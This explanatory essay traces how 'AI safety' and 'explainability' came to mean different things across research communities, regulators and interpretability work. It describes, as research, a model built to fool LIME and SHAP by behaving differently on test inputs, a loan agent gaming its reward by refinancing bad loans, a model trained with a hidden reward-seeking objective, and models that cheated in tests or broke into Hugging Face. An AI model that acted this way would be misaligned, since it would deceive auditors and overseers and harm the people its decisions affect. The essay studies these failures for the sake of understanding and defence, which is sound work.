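"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that researchers could study accidents in machine learning systems without invoking superintelligent agents, and that invoking them could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. But it expected the same problems to become more important as AI systems took on larger roles.

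Whether something is an accident in this sense depends on what the designer wanted and expected. The refinancing trick is an accident because the bank did not want it. But if the bank knew that its agent turned down nearly everybody from one district, and was content with that, the refusals would not be an accident, however much harm they did. An engineer applying IEC 61508 would not ask whether a harm had surprised anyone, but might not count a refused loan as a harm at all. Amodei and colleagues listed fairness, privacy and security under "Related Problems in Safety" and left them to other researchers.

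In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how a community formed around AI safety. They trace it to the early 2000s. Its foundations include effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. The researchers looked at four settings where the community attracts members and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

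In 2022 a fund backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, funded many of the community's organisations and projects. The community survived the fund's collapse. Its members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so their use of "safety" can reach policy debates.

Ahmed and colleagues write that people in AI safety are generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events. They chose settings where this community gathers and deliberately left out parallel ones, so the description may not fit everyone who uses the term. Still, the term was strongly associated with long-term risks. In 2021, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* defined the field by the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the field's landmark paper,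 even though that paper had set aside the most extreme scenarios.

### Systems that do not work

Researchers in the FAccT community objected that this vocabulary missed much of how deployed systems hurt people. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe examine the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software did not identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, which looks like an ordinary robustness problem. But Uber was testing the car on public roads because it still made mistakes, and had put a driver inside to catch them. The driver was looking at a phone, and managers rarely reviewed drivers' behavior, although they could. Accident investigators traced Uber's part in the crash to an inadequate safety culture, which lies outside the car's technical design.

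In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that scholars and policymakers too readily assume that deployed AI works. They started from a database of over 800 incidents and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had led to reported harm. Michigan's MIDAS system, for example, falsely flagged over 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. Some of their examples are safety failures in the ordinary engineering sense. Nest Labs sold a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that its owner could silence with a wave of the hand, then discovered that people could also switch it off by accident.

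Raji and colleagues called concern about losing control of an AI system "extremely premature". They argued that it assumes the industry can get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective, and that the main challenge is choosing the right one. This argument has not held up well. The CoinRun agent, which researchers had described a year earlier, failed at its clearly stated objective but was good at getting past monsters. A system needs only some competence to fail in a goal-directed way, and the models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were competent at many things.

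The complaint about products that don't work still holds despite this objection. But the 283 cases cannot show how common such products are, because Raji and colleagues chose failures from incidents that had already attracted attention.

Dobbe's 2022 chapter criticises *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for concentrating on the objective function, the data and other parts of the model. In Leveson's framework, whatever controls a process needs a goal that includes safety constraints, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and a model of the process. Dobbe applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, with the help of risk-scoring software, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The software did not account for what a false accusation would do to a family and had no safeguard against one. More accurate scores might have meant fewer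 victims, but those still wrongly accused would have needed a proper way to contest the accusation.

By 2025 Dobbe had concluded that a model cannot be safe in isolation, because safety depends on where and how people use a system, and that "safe general-purpose AI" is therefore an oxymoron. An alignment researcher could accept most of this and still study models on their own, since the people who design controls around a model need to know what it is likely to do.

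Other critics thought that "safety" had come to refer mainly to speculative risks in the far future. In a 2023 article in *Science* called "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wrote that making advanced AI safe also means dealing with risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. The complaint fits the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe better than it fits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which narrowed safety in another way, by leaving out harms that a designer expects and accepts.

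Some policy documents covered the main concerns of both sides in the disagreement over what safety meant. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) places its section on products that do not function as buyers expect under risks from malfunctions. In the first full edition, published in January 2025, the chapter on risks from malfunctions covered reliability problems, bias and loss of control.

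### Refusing harmful requests

Chatbots also brought adversarial machine learning into safety. A developer trains a language model to refuse certain requests, such as for instructions to make a dangerous chemical, and testers then try to get the instructions anyway. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe safety evaluation as measuring how far a system is capable of producing harmful outputs. They class red-teaming, in which testers pose as malicious users, as a kind of adversarial robustness test. The problem has the same structure as in Mądry and colleagues' formula, except that the attacker chooses among wordings of a request instead of small changes to pixels.

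In 2016, Amodei and colleagues distinguished security, where an adversary attacks a legitimate system, from abuse, where an adversary uses a system to attack other people, and treated both as separate from accidents. Somebody who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon attacks the system in order to abuse it. With language models, this combination went from a marginal topic in safety research to a fairly central one. The January 2025 edition of the international report, which Dobbe quotes, defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Its first example is dangerous information, but it also lists costly malfunctions.

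A refusal test measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, so it can miss goal-directed failures, in which the model may do something no one asked for. If testers send 200 harmful requests and a model refuses 190, it scores 95%. A useless model that refused everything would score 100%. The bank's loan agent might also refuse all 200 and still keep refinancing bad loans, because none of the requests involved its score for repayments.

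The two are easy to confuse, partly because developers use some of the same methods against both, such as training a model on people's judgements of which answers are better. A company can therefore report progress on "safety" that consists almost entirely of better refusals, and still be using the word as many in the field now understand it.

### Should safety mean all prevention of harm?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a very broad definition of AI safety, which they call the Safety Conception. Under this definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They compare it with two narrower definitions, which treat safety as preventing catastrophes and as a branch of engineering. They judge all three by whether they explain what recognised safety work has in common and whether they help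 to reduce harm.

They argue that a definition limited to future catastrophes would exclude much technical work that everybody counts as safety research, because work on adversarial robustness or interpretability concerns present models as much as future ones. It would also hide the causes that different harms share. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. A definition limited to engineering would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power.

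For the practical half of the argument, they imagine a research community that ranks projects and chooses which experts to consult purely by how much harm the work would prevent. A community restricted to catastrophes or to engineering methods would probably prevent less harm, because it would pass over some useful projects. They respond to the worry that the broader community would pay too little attention to catastrophes by saying that such work would still come first if it prevented the most harm.

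The argument about what safety work has in common is fairly convincing. The practical argument assumes a community that can tell which projects prevent the most harm, but funders cannot easily compare an audit for discrimination with a study of power-seeking. A wider label doesn't make that comparison easier, and specialised fields have advantages, such as people who know one problem very well.

A wide definition of safety would not necessarily help with drafting laws either. A law requiring AI to be safe in this sense would cover the refinancing trick without naming it, so a committee could write tests for bias and toxic language and reasonably believe it had dealt with safety.

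### Has the meaning expanded?

Fearnley and Habli offer a history of the term instead of a recommendation. They borrow the psychologist Nick Haslam's idea of concept creep, which is that words for harm tend to broaden over time. "Bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child. It spread horizontally to new kinds of cases, such as workplace bullying among adults and online abuse, and vertically to milder cases, such as unrepeated or unintended acts. Fearnley and Habli start from the engineering definition of safety and argue that in AI the term has spread horizontally to systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to emotional wellbeing.

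They see benefits in the broader meaning of "safety". Risk assessors now look for more kinds of harm, including harms that affect each other. Safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, may also improve. Because "safety" can now refer to so many harms, a company writing a safety case has to be more explicit about which ones it covers.

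Broadening the meaning of safety has caused quarrels within the field and may make the word too vague to use. The philosopher John Tasioulas said that the declaration from Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the trend to asking the US workplace safety regulator to also deal with discrimination and layoffs. Vagueness also makes it easier for a company to present a general improvement in its model as progress on safety.

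How accurate this history is depends on where it starts. If it starts with IEC 61508, discrimination and human extinction are both additions to the meaning of safety. But alignment researchers mostly used a common word for a separate worry, which goes back at least to Wiener, rather than enlarging the engineers' meaning. Extinction is also an odd example of a new kind of harm, since safety engineers have always tried to prevent deaths. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also includes people losing their agency and their ability to shape their future.

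Their evidence consists of quotations and examples, without year-by-year counts of usage, so it cannot show when the meaning shifted or how far. They call the expansion a direct consequence of advances in technology, whereas Ahmed and colleagues give a large role to forums, career advice and donations. Both explanations could be true, but the second makes the change look much less automatic.

### What 383 papers were about

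Before they compared vocabularies, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted 383 papers by the type of risk each paper addressed, in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They searched two academic databases for work on AI or machine learning that had words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. Following citations from 11 influential papers added another 117. After screening, they kept 383 of the 2,783 papers, or about 14%.

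| Type of risk, from fewest papers to most | What the papers study, for example |
|---|---|
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that bypass their reward signal or do not cooperate with correction |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that change over time |
| Adversarial attacks | Altered inputs and poisoned training data |
| Unsafe exploration | Agents that break constraints while they learn |
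| Lack of control enforcement | Agents whose goals do not match people's preferences |
| System misspecification | Misunderstood requirements and models that are slow to retrain |
| Lack of monitoring | Models whose workings nobody can inspect |
| Noise and outliers | Wrong labels and corrupted inputs |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that peer-reviewed safety research is much broader than existential risk. The papers they reviewed support this, but their method made this result likely, since a search for "robust" returns a lot of work on noisy data. They did exclude papers not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, but they acknowledge that they also left out the online forums and most of the preprints where alignment researchers publish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem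 outside academia. Ahmed and colleagues studied that ecosystem, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mostly studied journals and conferences, so both can be right about what "AI safety" means to the people they examined.

This classification has no separate category for goal-directed failures. Agents that bypass their reward signal are in the least common category, agents with mismatched goals come under control enforcement, and some work on badly specified rewards comes under unsafe exploration. A drafter who consulted this literature in 2023 could have found the problem, but only by recognising it under several headings.

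### Two governments drop the word

Governments had meanwhile begun using "AI safety" very broadly. Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele observe in *The terminology of AI regulation* that neither the literature nor regulation defines the term consistently. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used it for harms ranging from intellectual property breaches to chemical and nuclear threats. Fearnley and Habli note that Britain's AI Safety Institute counted biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety.

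In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

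The US Department of Commerce followed in June 2025, turning its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation for too long. The centre would test for "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also look for backdoors in foreign adversaries' AI systems and oppose burdensome regulation of American technology abroad.

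Both announcements favoured the meaning of "safety" closest to that in adversarial machine learning, where the danger comes from a person with bad intentions. British ministers named bias and ruled it out as a focus, which looks like a political choice rather than a misunderstanding of the word. The British institute still studied goal-directed failures under its new name. In 2026 it ran the tests in which all five models tried to cheat.

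## What explainability meant in each community's papers

The first AI programs that gave advice could explain it fairly easily, because people had written their rules. Explanation became much harder once programs learned their rules from data. Since then, researchers have disagreed about who needs an explanation and what it should contain.

### From expert systems to explainable AI

MYCIN, an expert system that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, helped doctors choose antibiotics for patients with blood infections or meningitis. Expert systems are programs that apply rules drawn up with the help of specialists. One of MYCIN's rules, for example, counted a gram-negative stain and a round shape as strong evidence, rated 0.8, that an organism was *Neisseria*. A doctor could ask why MYCIN wanted a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would display the relevant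 rules. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues justified these explanations on the practical ground that people are more likely to accept a program's advice if it can explain its actions.

The explanations were accurate, since they displayed the rule that MYCIN had applied. But they did not show why the rule was a good one, and researchers who later used them to teach students were surprised by how little the explanations helped.

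A neural network has no written rules to display. In 2015 DARPA, the US military's research agency, drew up a programme on explainable AI, which ran from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes the goal as systems that end users could understand and appropriately trust. Gunning's 2017 slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list questions such a user might ask, including "Why did you do that?" and "When do you fail?" These questions suit someone who works with a system, such as an analyst deciding whether to act on a warning, but someone the system has turned down for a loan would probably want to know how to appeal.

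### Several aims under one word

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) observed that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covered several distinct ideas. Researchers wanted interpretable models for at least five reasons: to trust them, to find causes in data, to know whether the models would work in new conditions, to get more useful information out of them, and to check that their decisions were fair.

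A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia would have been dangerous to use under new conditions. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk because, in the data, they died less often. They died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk.

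In Lipton's view, people ask for interpretability when a model's formal objective leaves out something they care about. An employer may want a hiring program to be productive, ethical and lawful, but can't easily put all of that into a formula. This resembles the alignment researchers' worry about badly specified objectives, although his examples come from hiring, medicine and policing.

Lipton divided the methods into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency means understanding how a model works, whether as a whole, part by part, or through its training procedure. Post-hoc explanations give useful information about an output afterwards, without necessarily describing how the model produced it. People explain their own decisions this way, since they cannot observe what their brains did. Such explanations can mislead, as when a university says it chose applicants for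 "leadership" and the word disguises racial discrimination. Lipton also found that published research offered little to people who wanted to contest a decision, which became a central concern of the FAccT community.

### What a refused applicant needs

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires US lenders to give "specific reasons" when they refuse credit, and a sample form lists 24, such as insufficient income. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) describe a problem that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor pointed out soon after the law passed. If a lender adds up points for eight factors and an applicant falls one point short, one more point on any of them would have been enough. All eight are then equally good reasons for the refusal, so listing them doesn't help the applicant much.

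Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, began with the person affected by a decision, who might want an explanation to help them understand it, contest it, or get a different result next time. They argued that none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic, and proposed counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the facts that would have changed the outcome. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have agreed if they had earned £45,000.

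Suppose a bank gives 2 points for every £1,000 of income, subtracts 3 points for every £1,000 of debt, and lends to anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 has 60 − 30 = 30 points, so the bank refuses. The applicant could reach 60 points by earning another £15,000 or by paying off the whole debt.

To find out which change is smaller, the bank needs a way to compare income with debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of people's distances from the feature's median. Like the median itself, the MAD is robust in the statisticians' sense, so a few millionaires hardly affect it. If the MAD is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt, the change in income has a size of £15,000 ÷ £10,000 = 1.5 and the change in debt has a size of £10,000 ÷ £4,000 = 2.5. The income change is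 smaller, so the bank tells the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough.

For a more complicated model, a computer searches for the altered data *x*′ that make this sum as small as possible:

*λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′),  where *d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here *x* is the applicant's real data, *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the altered data, and *y*′ is the score needed. The first term grows as the model's score gets further from *y*′, and the second grows as the altered data get further from the real data. The computer repeats the search with a larger weight *λ* each time, until the score is close enough to *y*′.

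How distance is measured affects the advice. This formula adds up the sizes of the changes, which tends to leave most features unchanged. If the bank added up the squares of the changes instead, it would tell the same applicant to earn roughly £11,000 more and owe roughly £2,600 less.

Wachter and colleagues tried counterfactual explanations on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Even this network had 941 weights, too many to explain one by one. They asked what would have to be different for the network to predict an average grade. For Black students, the answers included changing their race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that mentions only income doesn't rule out that race also mattered. They thought statistical analysis would work better than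 explaining individual decisions for finding bias across many of them.

Searching for a counterfactual explanation is almost the same as searching for an adversarial example, which Wachter and colleagues call a counterfactual "by a different name". An attacker usually wants tiny changes to many inputs, so that nobody notices, whereas a loan applicant needs realistic changes to a few. Even so, applicants can use a counterfactual to learn what to fake as well as what to change. In a milder example from Lipton, people raise their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, although this makes them no more able to repay.

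### Objections to counterfactual explanations

Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutable models, which are too complex to follow, from nonintuitive ones, which follow rules that make no obvious sense. They cite a real credit-scoring system, described by Taylor, that gave 39 points to people who had lived at their address for less than six months but only 27 to people who had been there for two years. The score did not return to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years. Anybody can follow this rule, but few could say why it should exist. If an applicant had been at the same address for two years and was 12 points short, the nearest counterfactual would be that they had moved recently.

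A true counterfactual explanation does nothing to justify the decision rule. Selbst and Barocas object that counterfactuals treat the rule as given and help people work around it, which shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the designers to the people affected. They want designers to document how they developed the rule, including which alternatives they considered and what limited their choices, because people need this information to judge the rule.

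They also point out that, by the 2017 proposal's own account, somebody who wants to contest a decision probably needs to understand its logic. This weakens the claim that counterfactuals serve all three aims. Counterfactuals are much better suited to helping somebody get a different result next time.

The three proposers, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), returned to the subject in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, a paper for the 2019 FAT* conference. They mainly criticise another kind of explanation, in which a simple model imitates a complex one for cases close to the decision. They compare such imitations to Newton's physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An expert who knows where an imitation is inaccurate can use it safely, but a refused applicant usually doesn't know.

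They still prefer counterfactuals, which a computer can calculate exactly, but they see two problems. A single counterfactual may not answer the person's question, and whoever chooses the explanation can use it to discourage a complaint. For example, a bank might mention the applicant's income when a different postcode would also have changed the decision.

### Explanations that hide a bias

Researchers who study attacks asked whether someone could deliberately make an explanation misleading. They mainly targeted LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that build the kind of simple imitation Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise. LIME makes many altered copies of one person's data, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. A feature with a large weight in this sum appears to have mattered a lot. SHAP works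 similarly but uses ideas from game theory to decide how much each copy should count.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that the altered copies often look unlike any real person's data, so a program can learn to recognise them. They imagined a company that wants to use a biased model and has to let customers and regulators test it from outside. The company could use a combined model *e*:

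*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks like real data, and *ψ*(*x*) otherwise

Here *f* is the biased model and *ψ* is a harmless one. Real people get their decisions from *f*, but the explanation is based mostly on altered copies of their data, which go to *ψ*.

Slack and colleagues made *f* as biased as possible by basing its decisions entirely on race in two crime datasets and entirely on gender in one loan dataset. The harmless model used a single feature unrelated to race or gender. The attack succeeded if the sensitive feature was no longer the most important one in the explanation.

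| Data | Success against LIME | Success against SHAP | Decisions still matching the biased model (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants in Florida | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,994 US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the biased model in every test case. Before the attack, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 for one defendant and every other feature a weight of zero. Afterwards, it gave race zero and the unrelated feature 0.42. SHAP was harder to fool. When the harmless model used two unrelated features, the attack's success rate fell to 67% for the defendants and 71% for the communities. The disguise could also reduce the discrimination it was meant to hide, since a quarter of the decisions about communities no longer matched the biased model's.

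The experiment shows what a dishonest company could do, but gives little evidence of how often explanations of ordinary models are wrong. A regulator could probably catch this company by comparing its real decisions across races, but would need access to those decisions as well as permission to run tests. Researchers have continued to look for defences, as in *SHLIME* (2025).

The attacker here owns the model, which is unusual in adversarial machine learning, and the victim is the person who asks for an explanation. In most of the work on altered images, an outsider changes the input to someone else's model without changing the model.

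The combined model also resembles a system that alignment researchers worry about, one that behaves well during testing and differently in use. Slack and colleagues built theirs deliberately, but alignment researchers fear that training could produce such a system without anybody intending it. More behavioural tests might not help in that case, which is one of the main reasons these researchers want to look inside models.

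### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal parts to find out what computation it performs. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term to Chris Olah, who used it in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers that began in 2020. Olah wanted to distinguish the new work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. People mostly used these maps to explain image classifiers at the time, but other researchers were starting to doubt them. A 2021 report from the AI company Anthropic, which several of the OpenAI researchers had joined, compared the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

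Researchers look for features and circuits. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a feature as a property that the network represents internally, such as a curve in a picture, and a circuit as a group of connected features that performs a task. One circuit in language models continues repeated patterns. When a model reads "ABABA", one of its components finds an earlier "A", others pick out what came after it, and together they lead the model to predict "B". Researchers can test such an account by changing one component and checking whether the output changes as expected.

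In MYCIN, the explanation was the rule the program had applied. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover something similar from a network that nobody wrote by hand. This is difficult partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first network's activity with a larger set of features, of which only a few are active at once. By mid-2024, they could do this for models with billions of parameters.

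### Four uses of "mechanistic"

Language-processing researchers had been studying the insides of neural networks since at least 2016. They looked for grammar in the activity of particular layers, linked single neurons to properties such as sentiment, and sometimes altered parts of a network to test what they did. Their workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018. When Olah's colleagues turned from images to language in 2021, these researchers were already working towards similar goals.

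Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. They had often taken up the subject out of concern that AI could threaten human existence. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums, and some argued against publishing at all, for fear of speeding up dangerous AI. Many language-processing researchers didn't know this work existed. When the two groups met at conferences, established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods without citing the earlier work.

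Saphra and Wiegreffe find that "mechanistic interpretability" now has four meanings:

- research that identifies the causal steps by which a network turns an input into an output
- any research that describes a model's internals
- any work by the community that grew up around Olah's term
- all research on interpreting AI models, especially language models

The first two meanings describe methods, and the last two describe people. Language-processing researchers adopted the label partly because it attracted students and funding. People who use the label have also brought back some of the saliency methods that Olah coined it to exclude.

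These two groups had similar methods and aims but overlooked each other's work because they published in different places. Confusion over the word "mechanistic" came mostly afterwards, so the social divide seems to have produced the ambiguity. This makes the history a useful comparison for the dispute over AI policy, where people often claim the reverse, that ambiguous terms produced the divide.

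Relations have since improved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-wrote, treats the earlier language research as part of the field's history.

### Are a model's stated reasons its real ones?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared a language model's explanation of its own answer with its internal computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one path approximated the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The explanation was plausible, but it did not describe the computation the researchers had found.

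The method gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also relied on a simpler stand-in for the model, so they had to confirm their findings by intervening in the original model.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, came closer to testing for a wrong goal. The researchers deliberately trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from the programs that grade answers in training, even when users would not want it. Four teams who did not know this investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders, but also searched the training data and questioned the model in unusual ways. The fourth team, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not find the objective.

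This is encouraging evidence that an inspector with good access can sometimes identify a model's objective. But researchers had planted this objective, and the successful teams did not rely on interpretability alone. A goal that arose by accident in ordinary training might be vaguer and harder to recognise.

Recent reviews are also cautious. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka conclude that most work recovers only fragments of what a network does. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether present methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss. They also warn that a partial or mistaken account of a model could give people false confidence in it.

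### Can a system meet one duty and fail the other?

If "explainability" covers both the reasons owed to a refused applicant and knowledge of a system's goals, it should be possible to provide either without the other. We can test this with the bank's loan agent from the beginning of this history, which earns points when the records show a loan as repaid and has learned to cover bad loans with new ones.

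The bank could give every refused applicant an accurate counterfactual and a proper appeal without revealing whether its agent predicts repayment or looks for ways to get loans marked as repaid. Either agent might refuse somebody who earns £30,000 and accept the same person at £45,000, so the applicant would get the same letter. The refinancing trick also harms the bank and the customers whose loans the agent approves, and a duty to explain refusals does not cover approvals. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations for favourable decisions too, but a letter about the income needed for approval would not mention the trick either.

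The broader kind of explanation that Selbst and Barocas want might do better. It would include a record that the bank rewarded the agent for loans marked as repaid, and an alert reader might see the loophole. Such documentation would be less useful for goal misgeneralisation. Even a perfect record of the CoinRun agent's reward would show only that the agent was supposed to collect coins, not what it had learned to do.

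Conversely, suppose engineers established from the network's internals that the agent predicts repayment honestly and pursues nothing else. A refused applicant would still not know that their income was too low, and might have no way to correct a mistake in their file. In principle, a complete account of the mechanism would let the engineers calculate a counterfactual for any applicant. But the bank would still have to tell the applicant, and knowing the agent's goal would not oblige it to do so.

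So a bank has two duties and can fulfil either while neglecting the other. It is less clear that the word "explainability" makes researchers overlook this difference. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that explainability commonly refers to why a system gave an output and interpretability to how it works inside, although they class mechanistic interpretability as a branch of explainable AI. Alignment researchers mostly say "interpretability", so their papers would rarely have misled readers about what "explainable" meant. The broad label is more likely to mislead people who read only summaries of the field.

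Even a drafter who understood the difference would have found it easier to write a requirement about reasons than one about goals. Lenders had been giving reasons for refusals for more than forty years when Selbst and Barocas wrote in 2018, so drafters could build on existing forms and case law. Nobody then had a method for identifying a large network's goals from its internals, and the methods available in 2026 are still not dependable enough for a pass-or-fail test. A standard that required reasons but not goals could therefore reflect what people knew how to check, whatever its drafters thought "explainable" meant.

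## Who works with and cites whom

Researchers can cope with a word that has several meanings if they talk to each other often enough to notice. Otherwise, each group's meaning can spread uncorrected, perhaps as far as the people who write standards and laws. Two large studies of research papers measure part of the contact between groups. The sources that officials credit for their definitions show more directly which research reaches policy.

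### Ties between co-authors

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 at twelve venues: four for machine learning, five for language processing, and the more specialised FAccT, AIES and SaTML. They drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and 11,831 papers matched at least one. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to discard papers that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

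Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of keywords it matched. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword, for example, scores 0.75. Papers that score 1 count as pure safety, those that score 0 as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers together. They then built a network that links two people if they have written a paper together. They kept only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, because the network was otherwise too sparse to analyse.

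Their main result is that 83.1% of ties join two authors from the same camp. They use this share to measure homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. In a second network, where a tie joins two papers with an author in common, the figure was 71.2%. They think it is lower because one person who writes a safety paper with some colleagues and an ethics paper with others connects two literatures whose other authors never meet.

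A high share of ties within camps does not by itself show that people prefer their own camp. If one camp had 90% of researchers and the other had 10%, and everyone chose co-authors at random, 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of ties would still be within a camp. The camps here are similar in size, so random choice would give about 50%.

To test this, Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two kinds of null model, which are randomised versions of it. In the first, they kept every tie but reassigned the safety and ethics labels at random. In the second, they kept each author's number of co-authors but redrew the ties at random. They made 1,000 versions of each kind, and homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either.

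### How much of the divide comes from the labels

It is fairly clear that researchers tend to co-author papers with others from their own camp, but how strongly depends on some awkward choices about labels.

An author's label and ties come from the same papers. When two people write a safety paper together, they gain a tie and both move towards the safety camp. Suppose every researcher writes three papers, one of them with a particular colleague, and a coin flip determines whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Each researcher belongs to the camp of most of their papers. This camp matches the joint paper's topic unless both of their other papers are on the other topic, so the probability of a match is 3/4. The two colleagues therefore land in the same camp with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%, even though neither prefers either topic.

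Shuffling the labels between authors breaks this link, so homophily under the null model is about 50%, and the other 12.5 points are counted as segregation. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors' labels. Homophily of 83.1% might well pass that test too, but by a smaller margin.

Mixed authors are also a problem because they make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as ties between people who work exclusively on one side. But by their definitions, someone who works exclusively on safety can never share a paper with someone who works exclusively on ethics, because the joint paper's keywords would count towards both scores. Every tie between the camps must therefore involve at least one mixed author.

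Judging by the published percentages, the calculation seems to have put authors who had published on both sides in whichever camp they leaned towards. Among ties that involve a safety author, 73.5% are within safety, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. For every 100 ties between the camps, there are therefore about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. The share of ties within a camp is then 491 ÷ 591 = 83.1%, which leaves no room for a separate group of mixed authors. Many of the people counted in the safety and ethics camps had therefore published something on the other side.

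The keywords are also rather crude. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a paper that tests a hiring program for bias could count as partly about safety. It also includes "explainability" and "interpretability", while "transparency" is on the ethics list. Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand and found false positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model later removed irrelevant papers, and its decisions matched those of human checkers more than nine times out of ten, but each paper's camp still depended on the keywords. Because the study sorts papers by words such as "explainability", it cannot show whether the two camps mean the same thing by those words.

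### Brokers between the camps

Roytburg and Miller argue that contact between the camps depends on very few people. To connect two researchers who have never worked together, one can follow a chain of co-authors from one to the other. The best-connected 5% of authors appear on 88.1% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics. (The paper's abstract attributes this to 5% of papers, but the table of results counts authors.)

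The figure is still 86.4% when the labels are shuffled. A few people with very many co-authors connect almost everybody in this network, regardless of camp. The divide between safety and ethics adds less than two percentage points to the figure.

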